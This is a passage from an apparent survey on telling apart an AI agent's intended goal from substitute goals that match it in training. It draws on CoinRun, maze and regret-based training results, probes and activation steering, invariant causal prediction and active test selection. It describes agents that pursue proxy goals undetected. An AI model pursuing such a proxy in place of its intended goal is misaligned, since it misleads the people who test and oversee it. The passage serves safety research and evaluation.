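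Asking "colour or shape" was therefore partly the wrong question, because the agents had not learned to use the variables that people found natural. This makes it risky to base a prior on naturalness. The colour grids did not explain everything either. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it cared about shape as well. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A prior based on a few dozen copies would probably not have accounted for such an agent.

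Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 maze trials per pair. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, although they had never had to choose between those objects in training.

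In these mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the 2021 result. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. If the goals in the two stages shared a feature, such as shape, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. Two agents trained on the same goals in a different order could then end up with considerably different preferences, so knowing only the final stage of an agent's training can be misleading.

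Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and they report that it works for types of training it was not fitted to. Such a model is probably a better source of priors than a general preference for simplicity, because experiments can refute it. But they could build and check theirs only because they could place any two objects in the same maze. If two targets coincide for every agent anyone can train or observe, a tester can only extrapolate from other pairs of targets, and the change from colour to shape shows how uncertain that extrapolation is.

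### A few separating levels in training

An agent's training may have included a few environments that separated the candidates, even if the tester can't recreate them now. The strength of this evidence depends on how common those environments were. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues obtained a similar improvement in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, after which the agent handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

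Smaller shares may have little effect. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing a substitute goal as well as possible can lead to a poor result on the intended one. Suppose such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training, and the best and worst possible results in any level differ by at most 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so on average

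$$\text{loss} \le \alpha.$$

If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, an agent with the substitute goal can pass. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, one distinguishing level in a hundred would not exclude it. How often the wrong goal survives depends on the learner's biases.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three simple mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, it kept going to the corner until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total. The result was similar in a maze with keys and chests, where the agent learned to collect more keys than it needed. In the third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough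 to teach the agent to go to the cheese rather than the dish.

Another form of training looks for the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best possible result, and uses them more often. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels soon become common. All versions of this method worked in the corner maze when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, worked in all three mazes at every non-zero share of such levels tested. With less reliable estimates of regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests.

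In theory, an agent that minimises its greatest regret over all levels will also do well on the intended goal in any mixture of those levels. But the proof covers only levels that training can include, and if the candidates are tied in all of them, an agent that pursues either one has no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other assumptions may be necessary if no accessible level distinguishes the candidates. In a further experiment, training that started without any distinguishing levels could succeed only if its random edits could create them.

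A tester can use these results to interpret an agent's history. Good average performance in training is weak evidence for the intended goal if separating environments were very rare, and somewhat better evidence if training included a deliberate search for the agent's worst failures. Either way, the evidence comes from environments where the candidates differed.

### Looking inside the agent

A tester who can examine the agent's internal workings has data that behaviour alone does not provide. In a neural network, these data are the *activations*, the numbers the network computes between its input and output. A common tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. If a probe can predict where the cheese is, the activations contain information about its location.

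*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes recovered an agent's beliefs about its own position and the location of its goal, along with plans several steps long. But information that a probe can recover may not affect the agent's decisions. For example, a network might represent the room temperature and still choose its actions based on the thermometer reading.

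Researchers can find out what a network uses by changing its activations and watching what happens. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that plays a puzzle with boxes and target squares. The researchers used probes to find activation patterns that represented parts of the agent's plan. In some levels, the agent could take a short or a long path and normally chose the short one. When the researchers added the patterns for the long path, the agent planned to take it and then did. Patterns from random probes were much less effective.

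Changing a model's activations doesn't always change its behaviour as intended. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined the activations of a language model agent just before it chose an action. A probe predicted how strongly the agent was committed to one action, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a length baseline and 0.371 for a position baseline. Yet changing the activations at the same place did not reliably make the agent choose the action the researchers intended. They tried only certain layers and directions, and knew of no change that was certain to work in this model, so a better method might still succeed.

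### Labelling internal states

Even a perfect probe cannot separate tied candidates if the tester trains it only in reachable environments. A probe trained there to predict the room temperature is identical to one trained to predict the reading, so the tester could label it either "room" or "reading".

The CoinRun agent shows how such labels can mislead. An earlier analysis by other researchers, using levels with the coin in its usual place, suggested that the network assigned positive value to the coin and that one of its features detected coins. When jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels with moved coins, the network generally no longer assigned the coin positive value. Several features responded to scenes with coins, often together with saws or coloured ground, but none was clearly a coin detector. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a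 comment that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, and that the method for selecting features might have missed one for coins.

Rajcic and Søgaard make the general objection that probing depends on what one takes internal states to mean. They add that probes, like behavioural tests, cannot easily distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it.

A tester can sometimes find better labels by changing what the agent sees. Suppose a program controls the heater and sees the dial and the frost on the window through a camera. The tester could give it edited pictures in which the window is clear but the needle is low. An internal state that follows the needle probably represents the reading, and one that follows the frost probably represents the cold. A language model has presumably read about broken thermometers, so sentences about them might serve the same purpose.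 If the program receives only the number on the dial and has never learned anything else about rooms, no such input exists. Its one internal state for temperature could then represent either the room's temperature or the reading, which is the distality problem again.

### Whether an internal change is an intervention

Suppose the tester has found separate states in the program for the room's temperature and the reading. If raising the program's estimate of the current reading makes it turn the heater off, the tester has learned what the program reacts to, but not what its goal is. To test for the goal, the tester could change what the program predicts its options will do. For example, the tester could make it predict that a certain command will move the needle to 21 but leave the room cold, and then see whether it gives that command.

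This is the knob test applied to the program's beliefs. The command need not have the effect the program expects, so the actual room temperature and reading can stay equal throughout. The candidates therefore remain tied if ties are defined by actual effects. But an agent chooses by the effects it expects, and the tester has made those differ. It therefore makes sense to count the altered program as a new environment and the change as an intervention. On that view, the candidates were tied only for testers who could change the room but not the program.

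No experiment described here has gone that far. The puzzle-playing agent took a different path after researchers changed its activations, which shows that they had altered its plan but not that they had identified its goal. To apply the method to the heater, they would also have to show that they had changed the program's expectations about the reading without changing its expectations about the room. If the change affected both, or altered the program's goal, its choice would be weak evidence of what its original goal was.

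## What can be predicted and done while the candidates stay unseparated

Even if no evidence of this kind favours either of two tied candidates, the tester may know that the agent pursues at least one of them. That is enough to predict what the agent will do in many situations, and sometimes to decide how to treat it.

ICP discards this knowledge. In a tie it returns no variables, even if every set of predictors it accepts contains one candidate or the other. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, recover it with *defining sets*. A defining set shares at least one member with every accepted set, and no smaller part of it does. In the room example, ICP accepted six sets, and each contained the room temperature, the reading or both. One of the six contained only the room temperature and another only the reading, so the only defining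 set consists of the room temperature and the reading.

For a defining set $\hat D$ and the true set of causes $S^*$, the guarantee is

$$P(S^* \cap \hat D = \emptyset) \le P(\text{the test rejects } S^*) \le \alpha.$$

$\hat D$ shares a member with every accepted set, so it shares one with $S^*$ if the test accepts $S^*$. The chance that neither the room temperature nor the reading matters to the caretaker is therefore at most 5 per cent at $\alpha = 0.05$. The pair qualifies only because every accepted set contains at least one of the two. If the electricity bill alone had also passed, the tester could not conclude that at least one of them matters to the caretaker. If the empty set passes, no defining set exists.

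Defining sets can also help when the list of targets is redundant. In the video game with four targets ("coin", "wall", "coin or wall" and "coin and wall"), ICP returned nothing even when every outcome was within reach. If the agent wants the coin, an accepted set must contain either "coin" or all three other targets. The defining sets are then the three pairs that combine "coin" with one other target, so "coin" is the only target in all of them.

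### Infant mortality and birth rates

Heinze-Deml and colleagues apply the method to United Nations data on fertility, roughly the number of children per woman in a country. Their nine predictors are infant mortality, under-five mortality, spending on education, exports, imports, income per person, growth in income per person, girls' primary education and the urban share of the population. They treat six continents as the environments. The method assumes that the continent affects fertility only through the predictors.

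To test a set, they fit a model to all the data that predicts, for example, the level below which 90 per cent of comparable countries should fall. They then check whether countries exceed that level equally often on every continent, and repeat this for other levels. At $\alpha = 0.1$, three sets passed:

| Accepted set | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | under-five mortality |
| 2 | infant mortality, imports, urban share |
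| 3 | infant mortality, education spending, exports, income per person |

No predictor is in all three sets, so ICP returns nothing. Every defining set must contain under-five mortality, the only member of the first set. Infant mortality is in both of the other sets, so the two death rates together form a defining set. The other six defining sets replace infant mortality with one of the second set's two other members and one of the third set's three. The pair of death rates is the smallest of the seven and the easiest to interpret. At least one of the two rates probably influences fertility, but the data do not show which.

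The researchers then ask what would happen to fertility if someone changed the predictors from $x$ to $\tilde x$. Each accepted set has its own model with its own margin of error. Let $\hat{\mathcal F}$ contain every curve $g$ that lies within the margin of some accepted model. The predicted effect is then the interval

$$\Big[\inf_{g \in \hat{\mathcal F}} \big(g(\tilde x) - g(x)\big),\ \sup_{g \in \hat{\mathcal F}} \big(g(\tilde x) - g(x)\big)\Big],$$

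which contains the true effect with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, here 80 per cent. One $\alpha$ covers the chance that the test rejects the true set, and the other covers errors in the margins.

For Nigeria in 1993, they varied the two death rates separately and then together.

| Change | Model with only under-five mortality | Models with infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| raise infant mortality alone | no effect | fertility rises |
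| raise under-five mortality alone | fertility rises | no effect |
| raise both | fertility rises | fertility rises |

Changing either rate alone has no consistent predicted effect, because at least one accepted model leaves that rate out. When both rates rise, all the models predict higher fertility. The researchers also simulated lowering both rates in each African country in 2013 to the European average. The models predicted lower fertility in most countries, and the exceptions typically already had child mortality close to European levels.

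The method was tested by leaving out one continent at a time and predicting how fertility there changed between 1973 and 2008. The table gives the share of countries whose true change fell inside the predicted interval. The random forest, a standard prediction method, used all nine predictors, regardless of which are causes. In the last row, the prediction is the average change on the other continents.

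| Promised coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Average change elsewhere | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The random forest's intervals were often much narrower, and they missed the true value far more often than their stated coverage allowed. Nonlinear ICP's intervals achieved their stated coverage at every level, partly because an interval that spans several models is wide and so more likely to contain the true value.

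This study is about the causes of a birth rate, not anyone's goal. The two death rates also coincide only approximately, so better data might separate them, but no amount of data can separate tied candidates. Heinze-Deml and colleagues add that they may have missed relevant variables, such as the spread of new ideas about family size. The reasoning still carries over to goals if the true goal is on the tester's list and stays the same across environments. A tester can then conclude that the caretaker cares about the room temperature or the reading, and can predict the caretaker's response to options that change both, but not to options that change only one.

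### Which predictions are safe

A prediction is safe with respect to a tie if every tied candidate leads to it. For a new situation, the tester works out what the agent would do under each candidate and checks whether the answers match. Suppose the caretaker knows what each device does and wants either the room or the reading at 21 degrees:

| New situation on a cold day | Wants a warm room | Wants a high reading | Safe prediction |
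|---|---|---|---|
| record cold, thermometer works | heater | heater | heater |
| lamp can raise the reading only to 18 | heater | heater | heater |
| lamp can raise the reading to 21 | heater | heater or lamp | none |
| heater broken, lamp can raise the reading to 21 | nothing | lamp | none |

In the second row, the environment separates the targets, but the best option is the same for both, so the prediction is still safe. The third row is one-sided because using the heater is a best choice under either goal, but a caretaker who wants a high reading might use the lamp instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their definition of a distinguishing level, because they want to know whether training discourages the substitute goal, not the reverse.

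Even a safe prediction can fail for other reasons. The thermometer may freeze in unprecedented cold, or the caretaker may have a goal that nobody listed, such as one of the many disjunctive targets that fit the same record.

### Bounds on behaviour in new environments

The table assumes that the tester knows what the caretaker believes about the lamp. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much a tester can predict without knowing what an agent believes about a new environment. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the tester sees the utility that each option produces in the original environment. The agent is *grounded* there, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its options.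 The tester doesn't know what the agent's model implies about other environments.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one 0. Blood pressure also affects the outcome and has two levels, 0 and 1. The data give these shares of patients:

| Treatment | Pressure 1, good outcome | Pressure 1, bad outcome | Pressure 0 |
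|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Now every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. For the 40 per cent who would have had that level anyway, the system expects the same outcomes as before. For the other 60 per cent, it might expect any proportion of good outcomes, from none to all. It therefore values A between 0.2 and 0.8, and B between 0.4 and 1. B's value minus A's lies between $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Since this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the tester cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

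The lower limit equals B's known advantage, 0.2, minus the share of patients about whom the data give no information, 0.6. The tester can rule out A only if the known advantage is larger than that share. Suppose 70 per cent of patients already had pressure 1, with the same success rates at that level (all succeed under B and half under A). B's known advantage would be 0.35 and the share without information would be 0.30, so the system would have to choose B.

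Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the range becomes roughly $-0.55$ to $0.88$. If the system learns that blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any value from $-1$ to $1$. Observing the system in additional environments narrows the range.

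Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent with a goal of its own. Suppose the system pursues a private measure of health, and the tester knows only that this measure is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the recorded outcome is good. The system then values B at no less than $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ but could value A as highly as 1, so B's value minus A's is at least $-0.64$. The same calculation for A gives an upper limit of $0.82$. If the tester knows nothing about how the private measure relates to the recorded outcome, the limits are again $-1$ and $1$.

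When candidate goals are tied, this reasoning gives no basis for prediction in exactly the environments that matter. If the lamp has never been on, the share of past cases with the lamp on is zero, and the range for any two options is $-1$ to $1$. Telling the caretaker how the lamp works removes the doubt about beliefs but not about the goal.

### Acting without an answer

Suppose the owner has to replace the thermometer, and the only model available has a knob that sets the needle by hand. This will put the caretaker in a separating environment, so the owner must decide beforehand how to manage the heating. The owner can leave the caretaker unsupervised, pay someone to check the rooms every week, or install a timer that runs the heating without the caretaker. Suppose also that the owner thinks the caretaker is nine times as likely to want a warm room as a high reading. The table gives an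 invented value for each result.

| Option | Caretaker wants a warm room | Caretaker wants a high reading | Average | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no checks | 10 | −20 | 7.0 | 25 |
| weekly checks | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |
| timer | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

An owner who averages over the candidate goals leaves the caretaker unsupervised. One who insists on at least 4 whatever the caretaker wants rejects that option and accepts either the timer or weekly checks. An owner who wants the best worst case installs the timer, and one who wants to minimise the greatest regret pays for weekly checks.

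The average depends on a probability the owner cannot correct by looking at the caretaker's past behaviour. If $p$ is the probability that the caretaker wants a warm room, leaving the caretaker unsupervised is worth $30p - 20$ and weekly checks are worth $2p + 4$. Leaving the caretaker unsupervised is better only if $p$ is above $6/7$, about 86 per cent, so an owner who starts at 90 per cent and one who starts at 80 per cent will choose differently.

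Worst-case rules need no probabilities, but their results depend on which candidates are listed. Someone can usually invent a tied candidate under which a given option goes badly, such as a goal that switches next Tuesday from warm rooms to burst pipes. An owner who took every such candidate seriously would always install the timer, because its value does not depend on what the caretaker wants. The owner therefore has to judge which candidates are serious, and that judgement is a cruder form of prior.

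Judging options by their worst result has another drawback because, unlike regret, it counts losses that nobody could have avoided. If one situation goes badly whatever anyone does, it determines the worst case for every option and hides how the options differ in other situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that this is why training for the best worst-case result can produce an agent with the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward even to a perfect player.

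The owner may also be able to keep the environment from separating the candidates. A locked cage around the thermometer would make the knob useless, and the safe predictions would still hold. This works as long as the owner can think of the ways the two targets might differ and the caretaker cannot find others.

### Keeping several predictors

A program that learns from data can postpone the choice between candidates by learning more than one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for image and text classifiers. If every cow in the earlier photographs is on grass and every camel is on sand, a classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background can both label them perfectly. The method trains one network with several outputs. Each output must give correct answers on the labelled data, and the outputs' answers must be close to statistically independent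 on a second, unlabelled set of images. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because two outputs that always give opposite answers may rely on the same feature.

The program then asks a person to label the images on which the outputs disagree most, and keeps the most accurate output. One labeled photograph of a cow in a desert can be enough to choose between them. In experiments where the misleading feature always matched the label in training, four such labels gave better results than two other methods did with 128.

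*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this depends on the unlabelled images. It compares Lee and colleagues' method with D-BAT, a similar method that trains predictors to disagree directly. In one task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and in training 0 always appeared with a car and 1 with a truck. D-BAT worked best when the unlabelled images reversed every pairing, while Lee and colleagues' method worked best when digits and vehicles were unrelated. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Training more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement. When the unlabelled images had the same pairings as the training images, neither method did better than guessing, as one would expect from the symmetry result.

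More recent methods change how the predictors come to differ. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need the separate unlabelled collection. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a sounder replacement for the formulas that approximate disagreement during training. *REALITrees* (2026) lists all the decision trees that fit the data almost equally well, instead of relying on chance to produce different models, and uses their disagreements to decide which example to have labelled next.

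For goals, an unlabelled example is a situation that the tester can describe without seeing what the agent does in it. A tester without a lamp can still write down what a lamp would do to the room and the reading. The tester can therefore keep one predictor for each tied candidate and see where they disagree, even though no reachable environment will show which is right. In the earlier example, the program with weights $(1,1)$ predicted the heater and gave no sign that this was in doubt. With two separate predictors, the owner would at least see the disagreement and know to lock the thermometer or ask for help.

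### Choosing the next test

The easiest separating environment to obtain may already be in old records. Heinze-Deml and colleagues describe a dispute about why birth rates fell in Iran. Some researchers pointed to economic growth and others to the spread of new ideas. Rapid growth began in 1955, but most of the new ideas arrived from 1967 onwards. Birth rates were already measurably falling in 1959, which counts against the explanation based on new ideas.

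If the records contain nothing of this kind, the tester has to decide which environment to make reachable. One rule is to choose the test likely to eliminate the most candidates, weighted by their probability. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that this works well for identifying exactly which candidate is true, if the tests are reliable. It can waste many tests when only some differences between candidates matter. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely candidates, each test checks one of them, and the owner cares only whether the last one is true. A single test would settle that, but the rule ranks all the tests equally and may need about fifty.

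Their remedy is to group candidates that call for the same action into classes, then draw a line between any two candidates in different classes. A test removes a line when its result eliminates at least one of the two candidates the line connects. Each line has a weight proportional to the product of those candidates' probabilities, and they choose the test expected to remove the most weight relative to the resources it requires.

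In the room example, the four candidates are the room temperature, the bulb temperature, the sensor voltage and the displayed reading, each with probability 1/4. The owner will act differently only if the caretaker wants something other than a warm room, so only the three lines from the room temperature to the other candidates matter. Suppose each test takes the same effort and reliably shows which side of its split the goal is on.

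| Test | Candidates it separates | Expected share of candidates eliminated | Expected lines removed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp beside the bulb | room from the other three | 0.375 | 3 |
| current fed into the sensor | room and bulb from voltage and display | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| display unplugged | display from the other three | 0.375 | 1.5 |

A tester who wants to eliminate as many candidates as possible would feed a current into the sensor. The lamp is the better choice because it answers the owner's question whatever the result. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends this approach to unreliable tests, which may leave some chance of error even after the tester runs them all.

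The payoff table shows the most a test could be worth. If the owner could learn the caretaker's goal before deciding, they would choose no checks for a caretaker who wants a warm room and the timer for one who wants a high reading. The expected value would be $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 9.5$, compared with 7 without the test, so the test is worth at most 2.5. If the same option were best under both goals, even a test that separated them perfectly would be worth nothing.

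Valuing tests one at a time can be a mistake. In the video game, suppose all that matters is whether the agent wants a single feature ("coin" or "wall") or a compound one ("coin or wall" or "coin and wall"). Offering only the coin leaves the odds even, and so does offering only the wall. Together, the two tests settle the question, since an agent with a compound target goes for both or neither. A tester who valued each test by itself would run neither. The rule based on lines avoids this mistake, because the first test already removes three of the four lines between the classes.

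Amin and Singh prove a similar result for learning an agent's reward from a fixed list of environments. Choosing the most informative environment at each step gives nearly as much information as the best selection of the same size. No sequence of tests can rule out the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way.

*Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) uses ICP's accepted sets to choose the next intervention. Under the paper's assumptions, a true cause appears in at least half of the accepted sets, and in all of them after a direct intervention on it. The method therefore chooses its next target from the predictors that appear in at least half. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) needs fewer interventions, and a single one may be enough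 if it affects all the direct causes.

Both approaches can mislead a tester who faces an exact tie. Opening the window acts directly on the room temperature, yet the set containing only the reading still passes. Gamella and Heinze-Deml exclude such cases by assumption. A change in the weather reaches every cause, but it moves both candidates together. The tester should look for something that, like the lamp, acts on one candidate without passing through the other.
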